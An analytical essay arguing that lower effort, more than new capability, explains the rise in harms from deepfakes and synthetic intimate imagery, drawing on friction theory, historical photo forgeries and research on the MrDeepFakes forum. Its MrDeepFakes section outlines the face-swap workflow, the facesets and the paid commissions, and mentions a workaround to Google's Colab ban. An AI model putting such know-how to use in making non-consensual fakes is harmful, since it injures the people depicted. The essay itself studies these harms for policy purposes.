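# Effort and skill as a safeguard against fake images, voices and text, and what happens when they are no longer needed

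## The argument that cheap production causes the harm

Effort and skill friction is the time, practice, money and trouble it takes to make something. In 1990, someone who wanted a convincing photograph of a neighbour in a scene that never happened had to learn retouching or find someone who knew how to do it, and most people who wanted such a picture did neither. Generative AI, software that produces images, sound, video or text on request, has removed much of this work. Several kinds of harm have come with it: fraud using imitated voices, fabricated political recordings, and fake sexual images of people who never agreed to them. Sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and faked ones are called synthetic NCII. A deepfake is any image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with machine learning.

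One explanation for these harms is that machines can now make things nobody could make before. Another is that skilled people could already make most of these fakes, but the effort involved kept the numbers down, and most of that effort is no longer needed.

### What it takes to make a fake

Production cost is what it takes to make one item, and it combines several different requirements. The maker has to learn how to do it, and needs equipment and photographs or recordings of the person being imitated. Each item then takes some time and money. A maker who can't do the work alone also has to ask someone else.

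People need to learn the skill and get the equipment only once. If this takes *F* hours, and each item takes a further *c* hours, then a person who makes *n* items spends an average of *F*/*n* + *c* hours on each. In a made-up example where learning takes 100 hours and each picture takes two, a person who makes one picture spends 102 hours on it, while a person who makes 500 spends an average of 2.2 hours on each. A long period of training therefore deters occasional makers but has little effect on habitual ones.

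The amount of source material a method needs mostly determines who can become a victim. A method that needs hundreds of photographs of a face can be used against a film star but not against most schoolteachers. When one photograph is enough, nearly anyone with a picture online is a possible victim. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) draws on day-long workshops that Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues ran for Google with 43 experts on online abuse between March 2024 and January 2025. A child-safety specialist made the same point about single photographs, and others at the workshops described targets shifting from celebrities to high-school teachers and students.

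Someone who needs help making a fake has to pay the helper and reveal what they want made. The helper may refuse or tell others. A tool that lets the person make the fake alone removes that obstacle. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early forecast of how attackers might use AI, makes the related point that people may become more willing to carry out an attack when nobody can trace it back to them and when they feel less empathy for the target.

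Most of this friction is incidental, meaning it exists because the technology is hard to use. Deliberate friction is friction that someone adds to reduce misuse, such as a fee, a daily limit, an identity check or the removal of a feature.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with production cost. Distribution cost is what it takes to put a finished item in front of people. Capability is what someone with ample skill and money can make. Capability and production cost have changed together in recent years, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a proposal for proving online that one is human, notes that the cost of a given level of AI ability generally fell while AI abilities improved. It also attributes wider access partly to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A rise in harm after AI got better is therefore not enough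 to show that better AI caused it, because AI also got cheaper in the same years.

### The argument, and a worked example

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Many people have a weak motive to make some kind of fake, and few have a strong one.
2. A person makes the attempt only if the motive outweighs the effort.
3. So even a small effort stops most of those who feel the motive at all.
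4. Take the effort away and they make the attempt too, although they want the result no more than before and the result is no better than what a skilled person could already produce.
5. The extra attempts bring extra harm.

For example, suppose a million people have a passing motive to make a certain fake, and 1% of them would spend ten hours on it while 20% would spend one minute. When the time needed falls from ten hours to one minute, the number of people who make the fake rises from 10,000 to 200,000. Attempts have increased twentyfold, and 95% of the makers are newcomers. Together, the 200,000 spend about 3,300 hours, compared with 100,000 hours for the original 10,000. Nobody's motives have got worse, and the new fake may well look worse than the old handmade one.

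The example gives only two points on a curve, and the effect of putting some friction back depends heavily on the curve's shape between them. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the time needed cuts the number of makers by the same proportion, which has to be about two-thirds to fit both points. A fake that takes ten minutes then attracts about 68,000 makers. The nine extra minutes deter 132,000 people, more than twice as many as the next nine hours and fifty minutes would. On that curve, small deliberate delays deter many people for the time they add. But the curve is an assumption, and if most of the newcomers would happily have spent half an hour, a ten-minute obstacle would deter few of them.

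A second complication is that the existing makers can also produce more. If the 10,000 determined people are still willing to spend ten hours each, and a fake now takes a minute, each of them can make 600, for a total of six million, compared with the newcomers' 200,000. Volume can therefore rise enormously without any new makers, so anyone testing the argument has to count makers as well as items. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast growth in three quantities that can rise independently: the number of people able to carry out an attack, the rate at which each could do so, and the set of plausible targets.

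The premises can also be false. Whether motives are mostly weak is a factual question, and the answer may differ between, for example, tormenting a classmate and swinging an election. Step 5 is less certain than it looks for some kinds of fake. A fake nude can injure its subject if three people at school see it, whereas a fake news story with so few readers has probably done nothing.

A scam specialist at the Google workshops gave a version of step 4 from the offender's side, imagining people who had never been fraudsters looking at the new tools and thinking, "Why don't I just do it?" This is an informed guess about other people's reasoning, and Kelley and colleagues warn that they heard from only one group of experts in each field and that the situation was changing quickly.

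### Where the idea comes from

The idea that small obstacles have large effects is much older than generative AI. *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is its best-known statement online. Its main example is China's internet censorship, which Alexander got around in an internet café with a free proxy. Local people had dozens of ways to do the same, and needed little technical knowledge. Alexander argues that the censorship worked anyway because people who don't already distrust the government rarely bother to look for a proxy. Other examples are a $200 rebate on an $800 television, which buyers never claim because of the form, and a blog that invited readers to email in contributions and received very few. Dozens of people from the same community contributed once they had a site where they could post directly.

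These are anecdotes, and Alexander acknowledges that emailing an essay to a moderator also felt presumptuous, so the obstacle in that case was partly embarrassment. In the post's one experiment, bidders at an auction offered twice as much when paying by credit card as when paying cash. That result concerns how much people spend and provides little evidence about whether they act at all. Alexander also admits to knowing no unifying psychological theory of why trivial inconveniences deter people. The argument about fakes requires only that they do, but without a theory it is hard to guess in advance how large an inconvenience has to be.

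Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), turned the observation into a scale. Level 0 covers things that happen automatically or by default. At level 1 an activity is legal, available everywhere and advertised; at level 2 it is available but annoying. Higher levels cover increasingly serious illegality, up to level 6, the physically impossible. Mowshowitz argues that current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or even 0. He says some arrangements break as a result because they depended on the annoyance, which kept people from exploiting a generous rule or showed that they meant what they said. When applying for jobs was tedious, for example, an employer could advertise a post and read the applications that came in. Now that AI writes applications, Mowshowitz says, an application for a software job sent through the public portal gets nowhere.

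The main example is American sports gambling, which went from level 2 to level 1 when it became available on phones, after which participation rose sharply. This illustrates the size of the effect, but it's a poor test of the cause because the law changed at about the same time as the apps and advertising arrived. The scale has a similar problem. It runs from mild annoyance to serious crime without separating effort from law, and for fakes we need to know which of the two was holding people back. Zvi adds that people are often slow to take advantage of a lowered barrier, and that norms then shift "slowly, then quickly". If that's right, a quiet year after a tool appears is only limited evidence that misuse won't grow later.

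Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, reached much the same idea from privacy law. The paper distinguishes explicit structural constraints, such as a fence, from latent ones, which are obstacles that follow from the state of technology and that nobody designed. These correspond closely to deliberate and incidental friction. Court files are the standard example. They were public even though they contained social security numbers and bank details, but finding a particular detail meant travelling to the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading through thousands of pages. This protected the information well enough that legislatures did not have to consider the issue. When courts put searchable files on the web, they removed that protection without any legislature having voted to do so.

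Surden makes two points about structural constraints that also apply to fakes. Policymakers tend to notice such a constraint only after it has eroded, because nobody chose it. These constraints also stop harmless and even desirable conduct along with the harmful kind. The difficulty of retouching a photograph held back satirists and hobbyists as well as blackmailers, so losing that difficulty also has benefits. Surden's account fits fakes less well where it describes structural constraints as close to binary, with conduct either blocked or unhindered. A determined person could always make a fake, and how many people were determined enough depended on how difficult it was.

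Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on the kind of constraint Surden describes. The paper was prompted by *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Alito wrote in that case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani calculate that following a car covertly takes five cars, each with an FBI agent who costs about $50 an hour. With running costs, that comes to $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days. A GPS tracker needs two agents for an hour to fit it, two for an hour to remove it, and a $40 monthly subscription. The total is $240, or 1/770 of the cost of following the car. A radio beeper, the previous technology, still required two agents in a car around the clock and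 cost $70,760 for the same 28 days.

They proposed that courts treat a technique as invading a reasonable expectation of privacy when it costs a tenth or less of the technique it replaces, and they concede that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The costs are easy to compare because the product barely changes. A tracker gives police the same month of movements that they could always get by following a car. However, the essay compares only prices and doesn't measure how many more people the police followed once following was cheap. It also leaves out the purchase of equipment, because a police force spreads that over many cases. This is sensible for a police force, but it would leave out most of the cost for a teenager who wants one picture.

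*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) builds on Surden's argument by asking how to restore an obstacle that has been lost. It collects examples of systems that were made slow on purpose. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, a delay of 350 millionths of a second, to reduce the advantage of high-speed traders. An iPhone allows four wrong passcodes without delay, then imposes waits that grow from one minute to an hour after the ninth. The paper proposes a compulsory delay of some minutes on any service that identifies strangers by their faces, so that a stalker can't learn a child's name while the child walks past.

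They like such delays because a designer can tune them. The passcode delay doesn't hinder an honest owner who mistypes, but it makes guessing thousands of codes hopeless. This friction targets repetition, so it would do very little to stop 200,000 people who each want one fake. Stopping them would take friction on the first attempt, which also affects innocent users. Friction can also lead to displacement, where people take the harmful activity to another tool or site instead of stopping. IEX can impose its cable on everyone who trades there, but a trader who dislikes it can go elsewhere, as can the user of an image generator.

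### The rival explanations

Those who blame new capability rather than lower cost point to fakes that no amount of money could have bought a generation ago, such as a live video call in which the caller has the face and voice of the victim's manager. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) lists seven ways in which generative AI changes deception, only one of which is the collapse of cost. The others include software that holds a conversation and adapts to the victim's doubts, persuasion tailored to small groups who never see each other's version, and the growing ease with which a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. Ferrara's summary still leans towards cost, since it describes a change in the economics and feasibility of deception, which existed long before. Human con artists do several of the things on the list, one victim at a time.

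According to the distribution explanation, making a fake was seldom the hard part. The hard part was reaching an audience, and social media had made that very easy before image generators existed. A commenter on Zvi's post compared this to Napster, the file-sharing service, where the songs already existed and the big change came from making them easier to spread. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that distribution is also the hard part of disinformation. The background on elections in Kelley and colleagues' paper gives this slight support, since some analyses found the harms from generative AI subtler than people had feared. Fakes had become easy to make there too, so one would have expected more harm if production were the bottleneck.

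Then there are law and norms. Perhaps people make fake nudes of classmates because they expect no punishment and their friends find it funny. Surden's framework is useful here, because it treats law, social norms, markets and physical difficulty as so many ways of making conduct costly. In those terms a person acts when

*v* > *e* + *p* × *s* + *d*

where *v* is what the fake is worth to that person, *e* is the effort, *p* the chance of punishment, *s* its severity and *d* the disgrace if others find out. While *e* is large, it hardly matters that the other terms are close to zero. When *e* collapses, they are all that is left. Weak law may then explain why there is so much harm now, even though the law was just as weak when there was little. It can't by itself explain why the harm rose, unless law or norms weakened at the same time.

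The four explanations make different predictions, although they overlap in places.

| Explanation | Volume | Makers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap production | Jumps when a tool gets easier to use, even if its output gets no better | Mostly newcomers without skill, many of whom make only a few items | More private people, often people the maker knows |
| New capability | Jumps when a new kind of fake becomes possible; stays flat when an old kind gets easier | Skilled or well-funded people first | People whom older fakes could not deceive or depict |
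| Cheap distribution | What people see follows the reach of platforms; extra items mostly go unseen | People who already have accounts, followers or an advertising budget | People a large audience cares about, or members of a tight network such as a school |
| Weak law or norms | Differs between places that have the same tools; moves with penalties and enforcement | People who expect no punishment, or who think the conduct acceptable | People whom the law protects least |

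The prediction about private victims follows from how many people want to see each fake. A fake of a film star can reach thousands of viewers, which may make it seem worth ten hours of someone's time. A fake of a classmate interests only a handful of people, so it mostly doesn't get made if it takes ten hours, but does if it takes one minute.

Reporters and platforms most often have figures for the volume of fakes, but these are the least useful for choosing between the explanations, because every row of the table allows for a rise. Information about who makes the fakes and who the victims are is more useful. The best evidence comes from an episode where only one thing changed, such as the arrival of an easier tool for making the same pictures or the removal of a feature from an existing tool. Such episodes are rare, and other things usually change too. For example, when X built image editing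 with its chatbot Grok into the social network, it made fakes easier to produce and easier to spread at the same time.

### When does cheaper become different?

One objection could make the whole dispute moot. It holds that when something becomes easy enough, people can do what they could not do before, which is what "new capability" means. *Cheaper/faster/easier makes for step changes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the case well. It argues that nuclear weapons and writing each reordered the world, though one is only a bigger explosion and the other only a better way of remembering. The post's author also went from taking no notes to taking 20 or 30 a day once a voice assistant made it roughly 20 times easier (the author calls the figures handwavy). Zvi agrees that changing the level of friction can turn an activity into a different kind of activity. Bankston and Soltani quote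 Judge Richard Posner's suggestion that tracking every car in the country might not be merely an efficient substitute for ten million more police officers.

Economists expect something similar. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a paper on how firms adopt generative AI, cites classical price theory, which predicts that when an input gets cheaper, people use more of it and uses that were never worth the money become practical. The paper's examples of new uses are commercial, such as a company personalising content for its customers on a scale that made no sense when a person had to draft each version. Abusive uses can become practical in the same way.

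The objection is right about effects. A school where any pupil can make a fake nude of any other in a minute differs from one where a single gifted pupil could make one over a weekend. But the conclusion about words doesn't follow, and accepting it would lose a distinction that matters in practice. If the harm comes from production becoming easier, making it harder again might reduce the harm, even if determined people can still use the technique, but if the harm comes from something that used to be impossible, a fee or a delay still leaves the new ability open to everyone willing to put up with it.

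"Capability" keeps its narrow sense here and applies only to single items. A tool adds a capability if it makes an item that a skilled person with plenty of time and money could not have made at the same quality before. Otherwise, it only reduces the skill, time or money needed, however large the consequences. A million personalised messages do not require a new capability, because a person could have written any one of them. Neither does a fake nude made from a single photograph, since a good retoucher could work from one photograph. A live video call with a stranger's face and voice was a new capability when it first became possible, but a later version that only makes such calls easier does not add one.

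Skilled people with unlimited time can fake nearly any fixed image, recording or text, so this distinction by definition classes most of what generative AI does as making fakes easier to produce. That classification is not evidence that easier production causes the harm. The argument requires evidence that the growth came when tools got easier to use rather than when they got better, and that it came from people who had never made a fake before.

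## Faked photographs from the darkroom to Photoshop

People faked photographs of one another for about 150 years before they could use machine learning to do it. During those years pictures became easier to make and to spread, but the two changes didn't always happen at the same time, so the old fakes give some idea of which difficulty was holding people back.

### Fakes from the darkroom

In 1862 obscene photographs scandalised Rome. They appeared to show Marie Sophie, the exiled queen of Naples, naked among cardinals, papal guards and the Pope, but they were photomontages, made by joining pieces of different photographs. Marie Sophie had won admirers across Europe during the siege of Gaeta, where at 19 she rallied her husband's soldiers, shared her food with them and tended their wounds. Supporters of the rival Kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia allegedly commissioned the fakes to ruin this reputation,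 according to Leonardi's *Lens on Women and Politics*, which names no photographer.

Whoever did the work had many photographs of Marie Sophie to draw on. Photographers often asked her permission to reproduce her likeness and she kept agreeing, so buyers could find portraits of her as a sailor, a nun, an artilleryman or a bourgeois lady. Most women in Rome must have had far fewer portraits in circulation.

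Later darkroom fakers also chose rich or well-known people, who could pay blackmail or whose pictures would sell to strangers. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*, a history that draws on old newspapers, mentions a gang arrested in Chicago in 1891 for selling fake nudes of society women. Another gang threatened its blackmail victims with "indecent trick photographs" in 1905, and a plot in 1936 targeted opera stars.

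Newspapers had staff who could fake photographs. In the 1920s the *New York Graphic* posed models to re-enact scenes that no one had photographed, then put the real people's heads on the models' bodies. Its editors called these pictures composographs and labelled them as such in the captions. One showed the film star Rudolph Valentino entering Heaven. According to American Heritage, such pictures helped make the *Graphic* the city's second-largest evening paper.

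The best-documented darkroom fake comes from Maryland's 1950 Senate election, because a Senate subcommittee took sworn testimony about it. Millard Tydings, the Democratic senator, had chaired an inquiry into alleged communists at the State Department. Late in the campaign, his opponent's side distributed a four-page tabloid with a picture that appeared to show Tydings listening intently to Earl Browder, a Communist leader. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) describes how staff at the *Washington Times-Herald* made it. Garvin Tankersley, the assistant managing editor, found genuine photographs of both men at the hearings in the paper's files, but the men were not close enough together. The art department took a 1950 picture of Browder, reversed it, trimmed it to fit beside a 1938 picture of Tydings listening to election returns,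 and photographed the two together. The caption called the picture a composite, but the senators thought it still looked like a real photograph at first sight.

As a favour, the *Times-Herald* charged only $1,440 for all its editorial work and for printing 500,000 copies, less than a third of a cent per copy. Printers in Baltimore had quoted $2,000 to $4,000 for the printing alone. The composite was a small part of the bill because the paper already had an archive, an art department and presses. Distribution took more effort. A Baltimore printer rented a truck to fetch six tons of paper, then arranged to have 169,000 copies delivered door to door and another 134,206 sent by post. He disposed of most of the rest as waste. The campaign had at first failed to report $27,100 in contributions, and the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration found that a substantial amount of this money paid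 for distribution.

Tydings lost by 43,111 votes. The senators concluded that the tabloid had some effect but did not decide the election alone, since voters were also angry about a sales tax and the whole country was moving towards the Republicans. The faked photograph can't account for all of the tabloid's effect, because it was in the bottom corner of the last page, while the front page carried a story blaming Tydings's committee for holding up arms to Korea.

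### Photoshop and email

In February 2004 opponents of John Kerry, then the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, emailed each other a fake of an old newspaper clipping. It showed Kerry on a platform with Jane Fonda, the actress many Vietnam veterans hated for opposing the war. Ken Light had photographed Kerry alone at a rally in 1971 and kept the negative in a filing cabinet for more than 30 years. He had sent the picture to his agency, which put it in an online archive, and about two weeks later it was circulating with Fonda added and a false Associated Press credit.

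As in Maryland, a genuine picture of the pair already existed, and the forger only moved them closer together. The genuine picture showed them some rows apart in the same audience, and Kerry's critics were already passing it around.

Accounts differ on where the fake first appeared. Barrie (2025), in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, says it was on a website run by veterans opposed to Kerry. But Rothfeld (2004), in *1971 Photo of Kerry Doctored*, interviewed the site's creator that week, who said that a woman had emailed him the picture and that he didn't post it because "It just looked too good." The woman told Rothfeld that she had found it on a conservative message board and didn't know it was fake. London Freelance's *Fonda fake furore* reports that two British newspapers, the *Daily Mail* and the *Mail on Sunday*, printed the picture even though the sunlight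 in it came from two directions.

Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, argues that the fake went on hurting Kerry after it was exposed, because it drew attention to his part in the anti-war movement. That's plausible, but the genuine photograph drew attention to the same thing, and nobody can say how much damage each did. Kenneth Irby, a photojournalism specialist whom Hafner (2004) interviewed for the *New York Times*, said the picture showed "the level of sophistication that average citizens can have". Irby was partly guessing, because the maker was anonymous.

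A fake from the next presidential election has a known maker, who fits Irby's description better. When John McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate in 2008, an unemployed website editor in New York remembered a joke photograph of a woman in a stars-and-stripes bikini holding an air rifle. She searched the web for a picture of Palin's head in similar light and joined the two in Photoshop. This took her about 15 minutes, according to *Picture of Palin Is a Fake* (Jackson, 2008). She posted the result on a private Facebook page that 289 people could see and told them they could share it. Within days it had reached the Huffington Post.

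She described herself as having "way too much time on her hands", and it's hard to imagine her hiring a retoucher or renting a truck. The argument about easy production assumes this kind of weak motive. But the 15 minutes don't include the time she had already spent learning Photoshop, and she was lucky to know of a photo of a body in the right pose and light. A first-time user would have needed far longer, and many would have given up.

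### Celebrity nudes, and the private victims who are missing

Sexual fakes are a better test of effort as a safeguard than political ones, because they can do harm without a large audience. From the 1990s, hobbyists traded fake nudes of actresses and singers on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, and later on websites. Anyone online could post or copy a picture for almost nothing, but a careful fake could still take hours to make. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that skilled users could join one person's face to another's body in Photoshop, but needed significant time and experience to do it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, describe the practice before generative AI as niche or labour-intensive, and say that fakes have since increasingly targeted people who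 are not public figures, often at their school or workplace.

Even after the web made it easy to reach an audience, faking photographs seems to have been a hobby whose victims were mostly famous. The effort of making a fake explains this better than the difficulty of distributing it or the state of the law. An evening's work in Photoshop was worthwhile for a picture of a film star with thousands of admirers, but seldom for one of a colleague. If private people had been protected mainly by the difficulty of reaching an audience, the web should have ended that protection. The law offered them little, since a woman whose colleague faked a nude of her in 2005 had few specific laws to turn to.

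In 1998 most private people had few or no photographs online. Fakers may have chosen celebrities simply because there were hundreds of pictures of them to choose from, as there were for Marie Sophie's forger. Source pictures are part of what it takes to make a fake, so this does little to support the distribution explanation, but it does mean that Photoshop skill wasn't the only barrier. The most informative years are therefore roughly 2008 to 2017, when social networks held photographs of nearly everyone, posting was free, and face-swapping software had not yet reached the public. The main remaining barrier was the work of making the picture.

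Nobody counted how many fakes of private people were made in those years. We know about Marie Sophie because she was a queen, and about the women in Chicago because police caught the sellers. A print that went round a factory in 1975, or an attachment that one schoolboy emailed to another in 2005, would normally leave no trace for historians, which must explain some of the apparent concentration on famous people. Schools in 2005 probably had far fewer fake nudes than they do now, because it's hard to believe that parents, teachers and police would all have failed to notice so many, but there are no figures to confirm this.

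The darkroom period is even less help in separating the two costs, because making a picture and getting it to people were both expensive for anyone without a studio or a press. Either cost could explain why fakes were scarce. The period does show that humiliating someone with a faked still photograph didn't require AI. By 1862 a forger could put a real woman's face into an obscene scene well enough to cause an international scandal.

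Quality did improve, though, so the rival view that better output matters as well as easier production may have some merit. Barrie suggests that public worry about digital fakes faded in the 2000s because people tried Photoshop and found that good fakes were still fairly hard to make. If so, poor quality and high effort were hard to tell apart, since a beginner could make a bad fake quickly or a good one slowly.

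### How law and custom responded

The best-known legal response to easier photography concerned real pictures. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held camera that came loaded with film for 100 exposures and required almost no training. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*, in which they complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life".

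Warren and Brandeis's legal argument depended on photographers no longer needing their subjects to sit for them. When a portrait required a sitting, the subject normally had an agreement with the photographer, and a court could find in it an implied promise not to sell copies to others. A stranger who took a picture in the street had made no such promise, so the two lawyers argued that contract law was no longer enough and that people needed a right they could enforce against anyone. Surden's point that policymakers notice such constraints only after losing them fits this case, although Warren and Brandeis noticed the loss quickly.

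In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy in a case brought by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The next year the state legislature banned the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The law helped people in Roberson's position but did little about a picture that somebody faked out of spite and showed to friends.

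In 1911, tourists in Washington could buy a faked photograph of themselves posing with President Taft. They needed no skill, because the shops made the fakes for them. A federal attorney ordered the trade to stop, although no law forbade it, and when one shop asked the White House for permission to continue, the White House refused. Then a fugitive wanted for human trafficking turned up with a fake Taft photograph, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill to ban such fakes, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on July 29, 1912. Lodge had reportedly come across a picture of himself with someone he didn't know.

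The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone who had not given permission, with up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. The magazine *American Photography* called it indefensible and warned that it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmailing lawsuits. It apparently never came to a vote, and there were soon reports of fake photographs with Taft's successor, Woodrow Wilson. Pessimists Archive blames the bill's breadth and argues that a law about proven harms, such as fake nudes, would have been wiser. The criticism of its breadth is fair, since the bill covered harmless souvenirs as well as blackmailers' prints. It is unclear whether a narrower bill would have passed, because the fake nudes of 1891 and 1905 don't seem to have come up in the debate.

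After the Maryland election, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration urged Congress to outlaw campaign composites that misrepresent a candidate, and to consider voice recordings and films as well as photographs. Maryland had already passed its own ban. The committee let the winner keep his seat, reasoning that it would be unfair to punish him under standards that did not exist during the campaign.

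Custom restrained some fakery that the law did not, mainly among people with a reputation to protect. In 1982 *National Geographic* used new digital equipment to move two pyramids closer together for its cover. Barrie describes an outcry, some of it inside the magazine, which soon changed its policy. Editors can enforce such a rule on their staff, and officials could put pressure on a souvenir shop because it had an address. Both kinds of pressure depend on fakes coming from a fairly small number of identifiable businesses. A person at home with Photoshop has no editor and may be hard even to sue. Light brought a copyright claim in New York against a man in Michigan, but the courts dismissed it without deciding whether he had infringed. In *Light v. Taylor* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal because New York's courts had no jurisdiction over the man,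 who worked for an insurance company and had sold only $1,500 worth of goods online in five years.

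## MrDeepFakes, a forum where deepfakes took skill

Software that could put one person's face on another's body in a video reached the public at the end of 2017, mostly through r/deepfakes, a Reddit discussion group whose members swapped celebrities' faces onto pornographic performers. The group gained more than 90,000 subscribers, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a survey of the technologies behind AI-made sexual fakes. Reddit removed the group in February 2018, and Twitter and Discord banned similar ones. Eight days after Reddit's ban, a website called MrDeepFakes opened. It lasted until May 2025 and became the largest open site for sexual deepfakes. It had one part for watching videos and a forum where members gave each other advice and commissioned videos.

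For most of those years, anyone could download the software and post the results for free, but making a convincing face-swap still took a lot of work. The site is therefore a fairly good case for studying how the effort required affected the number of people making deepfakes when posting them was already free.

MrDeepFakes started small. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of about 725 forum posts a month there from the start of 2020 to August 2021. That was 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018, the subreddit's busiest month. Journalists were writing about r/deepfakes at the time, so many of the people who didn't continue on MrDeepFakes had probably only come to look.

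The site grew quickly from 2021. In November 2023 it held 42,986 videos of 3,803 people, and the videos had more than 1.5 billion views, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024).

### The work behind a face-swap

A face-swap of this kind began with pictures of the target, and forum guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 of them, showing the face from many angles and with many expressions. The maker had to extract and align the faces, throw out bad images and, for good results, mark by hand which parts of an image belonged to the face. The program then trained a model on these images, adjusting it repeatedly until it could redraw the target's face with the performer's expression and pose. Training needed a powerful graphics card, and one member complained about the cost of electricity for running one day and night. Faces that were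 partly hidden or seen from the side often came out badly.

Half the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about technical problems. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) gave two groups of beginners, one of 39 and one of 29, two hours to make a deepfake. According to Han and colleagues' summary, non-experts could make one fairly easily, but it didn't look real.

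Few of the site's users made videos for it. The forum had about 611,000 accounts, but 1,880 users had uploaded a video. Of those, 657 had posted more than 95% of the collection, an average of about 62 videos each, and the other 1,200 or so had posted fewer than two each. This concentration is weak evidence by itself that making the videos took skill. A skill that takes a long time to learn should produce it, but Han and colleagues point out that a small minority also posts most of the material on ordinary social media, where posting takes no skill.

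Paid requests are more informative, because they came from people who wanted a fake and did not make it themselves. Members had posted 830 of these requests by November 2023. More than 90% of the 707 buyers had posted only one, although some may have placed later orders privately. Only 58 posts mentioned a usable price. Sellers asked for $87.50 on average, and moderators warned that anything under about $50 would be poor. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's estimate for a scene that was too complicated for the software and would have taken a visual-effects professional at least two weeks.

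So a person who could not make a deepfake could usually buy one for less than $100 if they were willing to describe what they wanted to a stranger. Several hundred people did this publicly in more than five years, a small number next to 611,000 accounts. The price or the embarrassment did not necessarily put off all the others, since most could watch thousands of existing videos for free and may never have wanted one of their own.

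Deepfakes were already getting easier to make by 2023. Members had linked to 141 code repositories, 17 of them for tools that needed little source material, in some cases a single photograph. Han and colleagues describe a market that had split into quick, low-quality fakes and expensive custom work. A community leader wrote that AI had made it harder to earn money from fakes, because people with less time or skill could now make them too.

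In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets people run programs on powerful computers over the internet, partly for free. Many makers without a good graphics card had used it, and one member had reported in 2019 that a job that took a day at home took an hour there. After the ban, users began to report that their sessions were cutting out. Members soon shared a workaround that, according to one of them, would take 30 minutes at most. By July 2024 some users said Colab still worked for them and others said it didn't. Han and colleagues think such measures add enough difficulty to deter some less capable makers. That's plausible, since 30 minutes of changing code is an obstacle for a beginner, but their evidence is anecdotal and the site kept growing after the ban.

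### Why the victims were mostly celebrities

The site's rules allowed sexual deepfakes only of celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on platforms such as Instagram or YouTube, or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who accounted for over 95% of the videos. About 95% of these people were women, and more than half were actors. The researchers found that 271 of them (14%) did not meet the site's standard, including 29 with no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of whom had few or no followers.

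About 86% of the people Han and colleagues checked therefore counted as celebrities. The difficulty of making deepfakes doesn't fully explain this share, because the rule would have had some effect even if a video had taken a minute to make. Moderators did not enforce the rule strictly, and 14% is probably too low an estimate of non-celebrities across the whole site because the people who appeared least often were not checked. Still, the rule gave anyone who wanted to post a fake of a colleague a reason to go somewhere else, and these figures don't include fakes posted elsewhere.

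There is also evidence that source material mattered. Members freely shared facesets, which were prepared collections of one person's face images, in hundreds of threads. Timmerman and colleagues found 455 people in the forum's section for celebrity facesets. But only 8% of the 326 threads requesting a new faceset produced a link to a file-sharing site. Once someone had done the tedious work of preparing a famous actress's faceset, every maker could use it, but a maker targeting a private person had to start from nothing.

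Buyers could sometimes get round this by hiring an expert, even when the target had few pictures online. In a sample of 263 paid requests, Han and colleagues found eight in which the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One of these buyers described the target as a partner, and later thanked the seller for delivering the video within a week from "just a few photos".

### The Take It Down Act and the closure

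On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which the Senate had already approved and the president had said he would sign. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made fakes. For adults, publishing a fake is a crime only if the person is identifiable, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intends or causes harm. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images when victims ask, but gave them a year to prepare. It does not forbid making a fake and keeping it private.

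MrDeepFakes closed a week later, on May 5. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reproduced the notice from the site's homepage, which blamed a "critical service provider" for permanently ending its service and said that the site had lost data and would not return. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the vote.

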